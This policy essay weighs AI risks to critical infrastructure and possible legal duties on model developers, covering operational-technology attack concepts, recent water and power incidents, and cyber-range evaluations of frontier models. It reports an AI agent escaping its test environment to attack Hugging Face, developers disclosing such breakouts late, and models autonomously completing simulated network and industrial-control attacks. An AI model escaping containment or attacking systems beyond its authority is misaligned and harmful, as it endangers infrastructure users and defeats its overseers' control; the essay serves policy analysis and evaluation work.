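# AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure and the Case for Legal Duties on Model Developers

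## What critical infrastructure is and how AI could disrupt it

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems and services whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security, such as electricity grids, drinking water, railways, hospitals and payment systems. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) notes that US utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. AI now adds to the problem in two ways. Capable models can help attackers or break into systems themselves, and the companies that run infrastructure are building AI into their own operations.

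Governments can therefore rely on the rules that bind utilities, banks and railways, or they can also place legal duties on the companies that train the models. The choice depends largely on who can prevent which kind of failure.

### How the law draws the boundary

Congress wrote the main US definition of critical infrastructure in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks. It covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. The definition is still law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Presidential directives list 16 sectors, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates their protection, mostly through voluntary partnerships, because private companies own much of the infrastructure.

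The wording gives officials a lot of discretion in applying it. Between 2003 and 2006 the federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries to 77,069, and an inspector general found that it included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear plants and dams. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021. Any duty on AI developers that refers to "critical infrastructure" will share some of this vagueness.

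The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022) defines infrastructure as critical if it is necessary for an essential service, meaning one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. The directive covers 11 sectors, and each member state had until 17 July 2026 to identify the organisations that count as critical. States weigh factors such as the number of users, the other sectors that rely on the service, and whether people could get the service elsewhere. A separate directive deals with cybersecurity.

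The US and EU lists both include energy, transport, finance, health, water and food. The US list also has chemicals and dams as separate sectors, while the EU list has space. Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024) reported that the White House left space out when it revised its policy that year.

Neither list includes AI as a sector, although the EU's digital infrastructure sector includes cloud and data-centre providers. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation to add AI to the US list, from chips and data centres to models. Designation would help protect AI companies by giving them federal support, such as threat intelligence and incident response. This is separate from imposing duties on those companies to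 protect others.

### From the tank to the office

A computer attack can cause physical harm only through operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. All critical infrastructure contains OT, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

Researchers use Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a room-sized testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, to study attacks. It produces about five gallons of treated water a minute in six stages, which include chemical dosing, ultrafiltration and reverse osmosis. According to *No Need to Know Physics* (2020), the plant's dataset contains second-by-second readings from 24 sensors and the states of 27 actuators, which are pumps and valves.

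At the first tank, one sensor measures the water level and one pump moves water to the next stage, a pairing that *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) uses as an example. The level reading goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly runs the equipment. Its control logic consists of rules such as "if the level drops below this mark, stop the pump", which it applies continuously without waiting for a person. Each of the six stages has its own PLC.

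The PLCs send their data to the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software staff use to monitor and control the plant. Someone at a SCADA screen can see the tank level and stop the pump. A database called the historian stores the record. A utility also has an office network for email and billing, which is often linked to the plant's systems because managers want production figures.

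An attacker can do physical damage by falsifying the readings that reach a programmable logic controller (PLC) or by overriding the commands it sends. Given a false tank level, a PLC will issue the wrong command even though it is working as programmed. *Evaluating Cascading Impact of Attacks on Resilience of Industrial Control Systems* (2019) modelled an attacker who wanted to reduce the supply of treated water at SWaT, a water treatment testbed. In the model, tanks overflowed and pumps ran dry. The study assumed that the attacker already controlled every sensor and actuator, which is reasonable when studying consequences but leaves out the difficult part of gaining that control.

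Segmentation makes it difficult for an attack to spread from a utility's office network to the operational technology (OT) that runs the plant. The utility divides its network into zones and lets only specified traffic cross between them. NIST's 2023 guide to OT security covers firewalls, which filter that traffic, and unidirectional gateways, which pass data one way only, so that the office can receive tank levels but cannot send commands back. If the barrier works, malware in the office delays the bills but the pumps keep running. One forgotten remote-access link can let an attacker bypass the barrier. Old flaws also tend to stay unpatched for longer in OT. Installing an update may mean stopping the plant, and OT Security Notes (2026), a summary of the NIST guide, emphasises that availability usually comes first.

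If an intruder gets through, the harm depends largely on whether staff can run the plant by hand. If they can walk to the pump, switch its panel to manual and work from gauges, the town still has water when a SCADA screen is compromised, although staff have to work overtime. This requires people on site who have practised it. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human labour and leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time, which would weaken this protection.

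The last barrier is a safety shutdown that works independently of the control system. At the tank, it could be as simple as a float switch that cuts power to the pump when the water is too low, whatever the PLC commands. Larger plants have safety instrumented systems for the same job. Independence is essential because one intruder can reach both the safety system and the controls if they share a network and passwords. A shutdown protects the pump and the people near it but still interrupts service, so an attacker who only wants an outage may trigger the shutdown deliberately.

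So the news that hackers "breached a water utility" is not enough to show whether the breach had physical effects. In the 2026 attacks on US water systems, as in any others, that depends on which barriers the intruders got past and which safeguards behind them still worked.

### Four pathways to disruption

AI can enter this picture along four pathways. They need separate names because evidence about one of them is often poor evidence about another.

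In an *assisted attack*, a person attacks infrastructure with a model's help. The model might find a software flaw, write code or explain an unfamiliar controller. The important measure is uplift, meaning what the attacker can do with the model beyond what they could do with other available tools. A criminal group with no experience of programmable logic controllers could gain much more than a state's own hacking team, which might gain little besides speed.

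An *unauthorised agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks and exceeds the authority people gave it. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI and other firms then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a human intended every intrusion. However, a water plant is a very different target from Hugging Face, and an agent trying to reach its pumps would face the same barriers as any other intruder.

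An *operator's AI failure* happens when AI that a utility or railway has installed makes a serious error, or when someone manipulates it into making one. According to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, operators already use AI for dashboards that supplement SCADA, for real-time load management and, recently, for groups of agents that support decisions. The danger depends largely on how directly the AI controls equipment. A faulty model with permission to command the PLC can empty the tank, while a faulty dashboard can mislead the person at the screen, who may notice the error.

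Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI built for uncertainty that can be represented statistically copes badly with cascading failures, because a crisis goes beyond what its training assumed. They recommend limits on autonomy, with four modes of human oversight that vary with the complexity of the task, the risk and the severity of the consequences. Their argument is about design, and they do not give a failure rate. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, expects AI to expose operators to new cyber threats but also to give them better tools for detecting and responding to such threats.

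*Shared dependence* arises when many services rely on one model or provider, so that a single fault or attack affects all of them at once. The proposal that Johnson covered rests partly on the worry that AI is concentrated in a handful of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. Pendleton and colleagues compare this with cloud computing, where several large outages bore out their 2024 warning about concentration. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a model outage does serious damage only where an operator can no longer run without the model. A utility that uses a model to draft maintenance reports can still run without it.

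### Who controls what

All four pathways involve three roles. The developer trains a model and releases it or uses it internally. The deployer uses a model in a product or task, such as a software firm that sells a control-room assistant running on another company's model. The operator runs the infrastructure service. One organisation can hold several roles. OpenAI was both developer and deployer when its agent attacked Hugging Face.

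| Pathway | Developer | Deployer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted attack | Which requests the model refuses; who gets access; monitoring for misuse | Customer checks and usage logs, unless the attacker is the deployer | Segmentation, updates, manual operation, safety shutdown |
| Unauthorised agent | The agent's training; containment during the developer's own tests | The agent's permissions, passwords and supervision | The same defences as against a human intruder |
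| Operator's AI failure | General reliability of the model; disclosure of its known limits | Fitting the model to the task and testing the product | Whether the AI may send commands; who watches it; the fallback |
| Shared dependence | Security of the model and its servers; notice of changes | A substitute model | Ability to run the service without AI |

A developer has the most control over an agent in its own test environment, where only the developer can act before the agent escapes. It has much less control over failures in AI systems that infrastructure operators run, since it may never learn that its model is connected to a pump.

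Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it outside the developer's control. The developer then can't check accounts or monitor use, and a user can train the model to stop refusing requests. Nearly all of the developer's influence over the model therefore comes before release.

### Forms a developer duty can take

A special developer duty is a legal obligation placed on model developers because of what their models can do, beyond the general law that binds everyone. It differs from regulation of AI use in infrastructure, which would fall largely on the operators who install it. Sledjeski's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure*, for example, sets out how to prioritise security measures if Congress decides to regulate such use. Developer duties take several forms, which differ a lot in cost.

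A testing duty requires the developer to measure, usually before release, whether a model could carry out or assist a serious attack. The developer can do this on a cyber range, a simulated network where attacks do no damage. The results help assess the risks from assisted attacks and unauthorised agents, but they are little help in predicting how the model would perform in a particular water plant with equipment the developer has never seen.

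A duty to publish a safety plan makes the developer state in advance which test results would lead to which safeguards, so outsiders can tell when it breaks its commitments. But unless the law sets minimum content for the plan, a developer can promise very little and keep that promise. Outside audits are a partial remedy, in which an independent examiner checks whether the developer ran the tests and followed the plan. How useful an audit is depends on the examiner's access and on who pays the fee.

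Incident reporting requires developers to tell an authority about dangerous events by a deadline. The late disclosures of 2026 are the obvious argument for it. CNA reported that in November, members of President Trump's AI task force discussed progress on national standards under which developers would report safety incidents. They also discussed ways for infrastructure companies to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Reporting is less burdensome than the other forms of duty, and the case for it doesn't depend on predicting a catastrophe. Because reports come after the event, they do more to protect future victims than to help the current one.

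A duty of care requires a developer to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and a court or regulator decides afterwards whether it did. This standard can adapt to new technology better than a fixed list of tests can, but developers have to guess what a court or regulator will consider reasonable.

The most drastic form is a power to halt, which lets a regulator delay a model's release or order its withdrawal. This power doesn't depend on the developer's judgement, but it also does the most harm when the regulator is wrong, because defenders lose the model along with attackers. It is of little use once an open-weight model has been released.

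Any of these duties may come with a harm threshold, which is the number of casualties or amount of damage at which a law treats an AI harm as catastrophic. The damage from a burnt-out pump in one town would probably fall below that threshold.

### Two objections

Critics object that the harms are speculative. In December 2026 the US government urged infrastructure companies to adopt encryption that can withstand future quantum computers. Its statement, quoted in Blaze Media's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), said that advances in "SI" (super intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI) "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This is weak support for the objection, because the announcement was about encryption and also called widespread use of these capabilities inevitable, including by cybercriminals and adversaries.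 But the objection doesn't depend on this statement. A legislature that acts before any large loss has to rely on tests, smaller incidents and reasoning about scenarios. People disagree in good faith about how much regulation such evidence can justify, though it justifies a reporting duty more easily than a power to halt.

The other objection is that sector rules already cover the danger. These are the safety, security and reporting rules that bind operators in a particular industry. EU states must identify critical entities and supervise their resilience. In the United States, CISA proposed in 2024 that companies in the 16 sectors report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The agency expected the rule to reach more than 300,000 entities, but the rule was still not final in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*. On this view, a utility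 has to protect its pumps whether the threat is a teenager, a foreign army or an AI agent, so a second set of rules for developers adds cost without adding safety.

That argument is persuasive when an operator's own AI fails, because the operator decides which systems the AI may access. It is much less persuasive when an agent escapes from a developer's test, because a rule for water utilities can make them harder to attack but can't control how the developer runs the test. AI-assisted attacks are contested because the utility can fix the weakness in its network and the developer can stop its model from helping the attacker. Evidence is needed to judge which of them would do so more reliably.

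## What past infrastructure failures show about scale and cause

Infrastructure failed on a large scale long before AI could have played a part, and those failures give a baseline for how many people lose service, for how long and at what cost. Five from the decade to 2025 are well documented, and nobody has linked AI to any of them. The two accidents did far more damage than the three attacks.

### Three attacks and two accidents

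In December 2015, intruders took over the control screens of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and switched off substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the SANS Institute, a security training company, and E-ISAC, the North American grid's information-sharing centre. The number of people affected was higher, because each customer is a metered connection. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. McLaughlin (2026) attributes the Ukrainian grid attacks to Russia in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*.

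A year later, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv for a little over an hour by hitting a single transmission substation with malware that could send commands directly to the switchgear. They may have intended a much longer outage. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security firm Dragos, argued in *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2019) that the attackers had also tried, without success, to disable the relays that protect equipment from dangerous currents, so that engineers who hurried to restore power would risk damaging it.

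In May 2021, a criminal group encrypted Colonial Pipeline's business computers. The company shut the pipeline down itself because it didn't know how far the intruders had got. The pipeline carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. It stayed shut for five days, and panic buying emptied thousands of filling stations. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered about $2.3 million. The cost to drivers and businesses was surely much larger, but there is no accepted figure.

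A faulty software update, not an attack, caused the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent the update to its customers, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't download the fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures. Parametrix, a firm that models cyber losses for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, so the worldwide total must be higher.

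The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 affected even more people. Voltage on the Spanish grid rose out of control, generators disconnected to protect themselves, and the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal, home to nearly 60 million people, collapsed within seconds. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the collapse to cascading overvoltage, and the Spanish government's inquiry found no sign of a cyberattack. Operators had the transmission networks running again by early the next morning. Spain's main employers' federation estimated that the blackout cost the country €1.6 billion, or about 0.1 per cent of GDP.

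| Failure | Cause | Reach | Recovery | Loss estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Attack on control systems | About 225,000 customers | Up to about 6 hours | No accepted figure |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Attack on one substation | Part of Kyiv | Just over 1 hour | No accepted figure |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Ransomware, then a precautionary shutdown | Fuel buyers on the US East Coast | 5 days to restart | $4.4 million ransom; wider cost unknown |
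| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty software update | About 8.5 million computers | Hours to more than a week | $5.4 billion for large US firms |
| Iberia, 2025 | Voltage failure | Nearly 60 million people | Up to about 16 hours | €1.6 billion for Spain |

These five famous cases are evidence that a failure can become very large without a skilled attacker. The CrowdStrike and Iberian failures spread because so many services depended on one supplier's update or one synchronised grid, whereas the attackers in Ukraine had to work to switch off each substation. The cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, since small failures rarely become famous.

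### The 2026 attacks on US water systems

The summer 2026 campaign against US water utilities is the most useful recent baseline for deliberate attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that on 26 and 27 July, attackers targeted operational technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota.

Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, had the clearest loss of service. The attackers shut down the controls for its well and treatment plant, leaving the city for a time with only the water in its tower, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). The mayor said staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). McLaughlin puts the time at a couple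 of hours and adds that workers took manual control of the pump.

Elsewhere in the state, the attacks mostly inconvenienced staff. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, had communication problems at two water towers and several wastewater lift stations, which pump sewage up to a higher pipe. The city ran them by hand and restored communications by Tuesday afternoon. South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost some automated control but kept their services running, though Maple Plain declared a local emergency.

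The attackers' method was crude. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (FBI and EPA, 2026) explains that they reached PLCs connected directly to the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords. Staff could then no longer monitor the equipment, and in some cases it stopped working. McLaughlin found that many of the devices still had their factory passwords. A utility could also be exposed without knowing it. CISA (2026) warned that some of the controllers were reachable through cellular modems that operators or contractors had installed and that might not appear in the utility's records.

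Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure to the FBI. Low pressure is a health concern because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so utilities tell people to boil their water. Officials in Clayton County, outside Atlanta, issued a brief boil-water advisory after a pump station failed overnight. A Minnesota police memo obtained by CNN described the attackers' likely aim as loss of pressure followed by contamination. 10News' *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, which carried CNN's report, noted that nobody had reported contamination.

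The count grew over the following month. On 30 July the FBI had reports from utilities in at least seven states. A week later the count was at least a dozen states, according to unnamed sources in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. In August CISA said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July. It isn't clear what counts as one system. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) treats the number as a count of utilities, while TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* treats it as a count of exposed PLCs, of which one utility can have several. The targeted systems also didn't necessarily lose service. Even if each one was a separate utility, 100 utilities are fewer than one in a thousand of the more than 150,000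 US water and wastewater systems.

There is a similar problem with severity, because SecureWorld's account is too reassuring. It reported CISA's view that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, and described them as largely attempts at reconnaissance and access. But CISA's own alert of 30 July reported boil-water notices and sustained manual operation, so CISA must be using "significant" to mean something worse than these. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told McLaughlin he couldn't recall so many targets at once "with operational impact". He also knew of victims outside the water sector.

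According to the FBI and EPA, how badly each utility fared depended on whether the PLC only monitored equipment or also controlled it, which model it was, what it was connected to, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. The utility or its contractors controlled all of these factors, and none depended on the attackers' skill.

### Attribution and the question of AI

Iran is the main suspect, but the US government had not formally blamed it by mid-August. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that US intelligence agencies judged Iran likely responsible but had not reached a definitive conclusion. The FBI and EPA named no culprit. Officials were also wary that someone else might have staged the attack to look Iranian. President Trump publicly doubted Iran's involvement and blamed the Minnesota authorities, without giving evidence.

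The circumstantial case for Iranian involvement is fairly strong. The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February. Days before the Minnesota attacks, US agencies updated the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory on a campaign that had been disrupting PLCs since at least March. CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian-affiliated group, had compromised at least 75 devices in an earlier campaign that began in November 2023.

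On 12 August, McLaughlin wrote that no known Iranian group had taken credit. According to Mondaq, news outlets reported the next day that two groups, APT IRAN and CyberAv3ngers, had claimed responsibility. These claims may not be independent, because the FBI's advisory lists "APT Iran" as another name for CyberAv3ngers. Hackers also have reasons to claim attacks they didn't carry out. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* described the water attacks only as suspected Iranian work.

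There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI. Neither the FBI and EPA notice nor CISA's July alert mentions it. The closest thing is a comment in SecureWorld about attackers in general. Dana Simberkoff, an executive at the software company AvePoint, said AI helps them find exposed equipment and work faster, but added that "the vulnerabilities were already there". Investigators did find AI use in an intrusion at a Mexican water utility.

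The attackers could have used AI without leaving evidence of it, since a program written by a model to search for exposed controllers would look much the same in the victim's logs as one written by a person. But the attack needed so little skill that any help from AI was probably small. A duty on AI developers seems unlikely to have helped Braham, whereas taking the controller off the internet would have. The federal response has accordingly focused on operators, who often comply poorly with existing security rules. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the White House had chosen Texas for a six-month pilot, Project Watershed 250, which gives water utilities free help finding and fixing weaknesses.

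### The reported shutdown of a British power plant

In August 2026 The Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. This account involves three claims, some better supported than others.

Michael Shanks, the UK energy minister, confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator", according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). The claim that the shutdown lasted four days comes only from The Telegraph's unnamed sources. Iran's role is suspected but unconfirmed. Many outlets repeated The Telegraph's story and added official comment, so the number of reports adds little to the evidence. Nobody has published how the attackers got in, so there is no evidence on whether AI was involved.

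Customers didn't notice the reported shutdown. According to Mint's *Iran-linked hackers shut down UK power plant for four days*, the energy department said there was never any risk to the wider electricity system. A government source quoted in Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* called the site "less than a rounding error" beside the capacity of the grid, and said it was far below the size at which a generator must legally notify the government of cyber activity. Officials learned of this incident anyway, but a rule with that threshold will miss some attacks on small sites like the ones attackers targeted in Minnesota.

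### Why intrusions rarely cause lasting damage

An intruder can use one weak password to lock a utility out of a pump's controller, but destroying the pump is much harder. The attacker has to know what the controller is connected to, which commands would push the pump past its limits, and which safeguards would stop it first. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges, but the US and Israeli governments built it for a particular kind of plant. The attackers who hit Ukraine's power grid in 2016 also seem to have studied their target closely, and the destructive part of their plan still failed.

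Physical backups also give defenders time. Braham had a full water tower, and its staff could restart the pump themselves. The British grid had other generators. Because these protections don't depend on computers, they work against an attacker who is better at computing than the defenders.

Many intruders don't want to break anything. Ransomware gangs want payment, and spies want to stay hidden. Alex Orleans of the security firm Sublime Security told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Iran seems to want psychological effect more than destruction. The record of past failures is therefore less reassuring than it may appear. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has held access to US infrastructure for years, and US officials fear it is saving that access for a war, so its restraint so far is weak evidence of what it could do.

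Physical damage is also easier to cause when a harmful command looks like an ordinary setting. NDTV, citing a Wall Street Journal report, described an attack in Europe that heated hundreds of grocery refrigerators to as much as 49 degrees Celsius and spoiled the food. The attackers did not need deep knowledge of refrigeration.

Lasting damage would become common only if attackers could learn about industrial processes more easily, and there are signs that this is starting to happen. The FBI's advisory describes a victim whose PLC kept its normal functions while new logic overrode the instructions that kept operating conditions safe. Across the campaign, the attackers' changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without any warning to staff. This is more worrying than a changed password, and it strengthens the case for shutdowns that don't run through the PLC.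 Capable AI models could plausibly make such knowledge easier to acquire, though the water attacks aren't evidence that they have.

Attackers would also gain a lot from being able to reuse their methods. Water systems differ, so a method developed for one plant normally needs changes before it works at another. But the FBI and EPA noticed that outside contractors had provided similar network set-ups to several victims, and warned that this could help attackers succeed at more sites.

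Finally, recovery would have to become slower. If utilities cut the staff who can run a plant by hand, or if one attack hits more sites than the available crews can visit, a lockout that now lasts two hours could last for days. Spare parts matter even more on the electricity grid, because manufacturers build large transformers to order and a replacement can take years. If an attack destroyed several transformers, restoring backups would not undo the harm.

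### What a blackout costs

A simple calculation shows how uncertain loss estimates are even when the facts of an outage are known. Suppose that one million households, each using an average of 1.2 kW, lose power for 48 hours. The electricity they go without is

1,000,000 × 1.2 kW × 48 h = 57.6 million kWh, or 57.6 GWh.

Economists estimate the cost of an outage by multiplying the undelivered electricity by the value of lost load, which is the cost to customers of each unit they don't receive. This value is far higher than the price on a bill because, for example, a freezer full of spoiled food costs more than the power that would have kept it cold. At an illustrative $10 per kWh, the loss is $576 million, or $576 per household.

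The loss estimate varies widely depending on which published value per kWh is used. *Updated Value of Service Reliability Estimates for Electric Utility Customers in the United States* (Sullivan, Schellenberg and Blundell, 2015) puts the cost to households at about $1.30 per kWh for a 16-hour outage, which lowers the estimated loss to about $75 million. A 2024 study for the Texas grid by the consultancy Brattle puts the cost at about $35.70 per kWh, which raises the estimated loss to about $2.06 billion, some 27 times as much.

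Most of the gap arises because Brattle's value includes businesses, which lose far more per kWh than homes do. That makes it too high for an outage that affects only households. The lower value fits households better but probably understates the harm here, because it comes from estimates designed for outages of no more than 24 hours. By the second day phone batteries are flat, and people who depend on medical equipment at home may be in danger. A real blackout also cuts power to shops and factories, so the $10 figure is at most a defensible middle value.

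The best-known estimate for a large cyber-caused blackout is much higher. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a hypothetical attack that damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power. It estimates the cost to the US economy at $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most severe version.

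The $243 billion figure is about 420 times the $576 million in the worked example. At 2.5 people per household, the Lloyd's scenario affects about 37 times as many people, so its cost per person is about 11 times as high. The scenario counts lost trade and disrupted supply chains over several years, and some areas wait weeks for power because the damaged generators can't run. The Lloyd's report calls the scenario improbable but technically possible. It assumes that the attack wrecks the generators, which attackers have almost never managed so far.

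## Controlled tests of AI attacks on industrial systems

Attackers used Claude against a Mexican water utility but failed to reach its controls, and nobody has publicly blamed AI for the recent attacks that did disrupt water and power services. The argument that AI makes such disruption more likely therefore relies heavily on laboratory tests. These tests measure three different abilities. Planning is working out the steps that would reach a target. Executing is carrying out those steps on working machines, where commands fail and unexpected problems arise. Causing physical damage means pushing equipment past its limits despite alarms, manual controls and independent shutdowns. A model that can write a good plan for flooding a pumping station may be unable to log in to it, but news reports often treat success at one of these abilities as success at all three.

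### How a cyber range works

The builders of a cyber range plant a chain of weaknesses in a simulated network of virtual computers, so that breaking into one machine gives the attacker what it needs to reach the next. Researchers connect a model to a command line through a scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. They give the model a goal and a budget of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. The model works alone until it reaches the goal or uses up the budget, and the researchers count the steps it completed.

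A range for industry also needs a physical process, real or simulated. pv magazine's *New simulation platform lets energy operators train against realistic cyberattacks* (2026) describes PowerRange, a German platform that joins simulated office and control networks to a model of how a grid generates and distributes power. For NATO's Locked Shields exercise, the SANS Institute assembled close to 70 physical industrial devices for 16 teams of people to defend, according to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*. A mistake could throttle a turbine or open a breaker. Both projects train people rather than test AI models, but they are a useful standard for judging how realistic the AI tests are.

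### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built the best-known ranges for measuring AI attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system, including an IT portion the attacker must get through.

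Early in 2026 there was good reason to doubt that a model could finish either one. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attack sequences, according to TechInformed's summary, *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. Agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

That conclusion was soon outdated. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model.

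| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not completed | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, while AISI's later post reports 3. The difference hardly matters because ten runs is a very small sample. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The rise from three to six successes between the two Mythos checkpoints could also be due to chance.

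The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to luck, since a single completed run shows that a model can do it. The early checkpoint got stuck in the IT portion and never reached the industrial equipment, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking such equipment. The later checkpoint got through the IT portion and finished the attack on the simulated controls. AISI does not seem to have published a Cooling Tower score for any newer closed model, so how much better the models of late 2026 would do is unknown, though they are unlikely to do worse.

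The change between checkpoints also matters for any legal duty to test. The result on the industrial range went from failure to success, though Anthropic had not announced a new model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that outside partners received the later checkpoint. If a law had required only one test, before the model's first release, that test would have shown only the failure.

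Open-weight models are some months behind closed models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far on the range The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. On shorter tasks the gap was about four months. For most of 2025 AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence than the results on shorter tasks, because it has few ranges, and a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long task.

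The open models matter more than their scores suggest because they cost less to run. A full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. But repetition helps only if the model sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the frontier.

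### A network without a planted route

A test range with planted weaknesses can overstate a model's ability, because there is always a way in and the flaws tend to resemble ones that people have written about. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that in tests by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, every model scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, while nine frontier models all scored zero on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large software library. Booz Allen also wrote that Mythos understood the genuine flaw well enough to exploit it, which makes the finding a little less clear. Still, the gap is wide enough to make high scores on planted flaws look less impressive.

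AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, addresses part of this criticism. It simulates a company that does sensitive research, with hardened security and no planted route to the goal. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of the research systems in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

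GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models received a goal but no hints. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, and AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment, but it is relevant to infrastructure because attackers often reach a utility's plant through its office network, and because the early Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT portion of Cooling Tower. If office defences become easier for models to beat, utilities will have to rely more on the barrier between the office and the plant.

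Some of the test conditions helped the models. A misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended, and a Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched the network or responded. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

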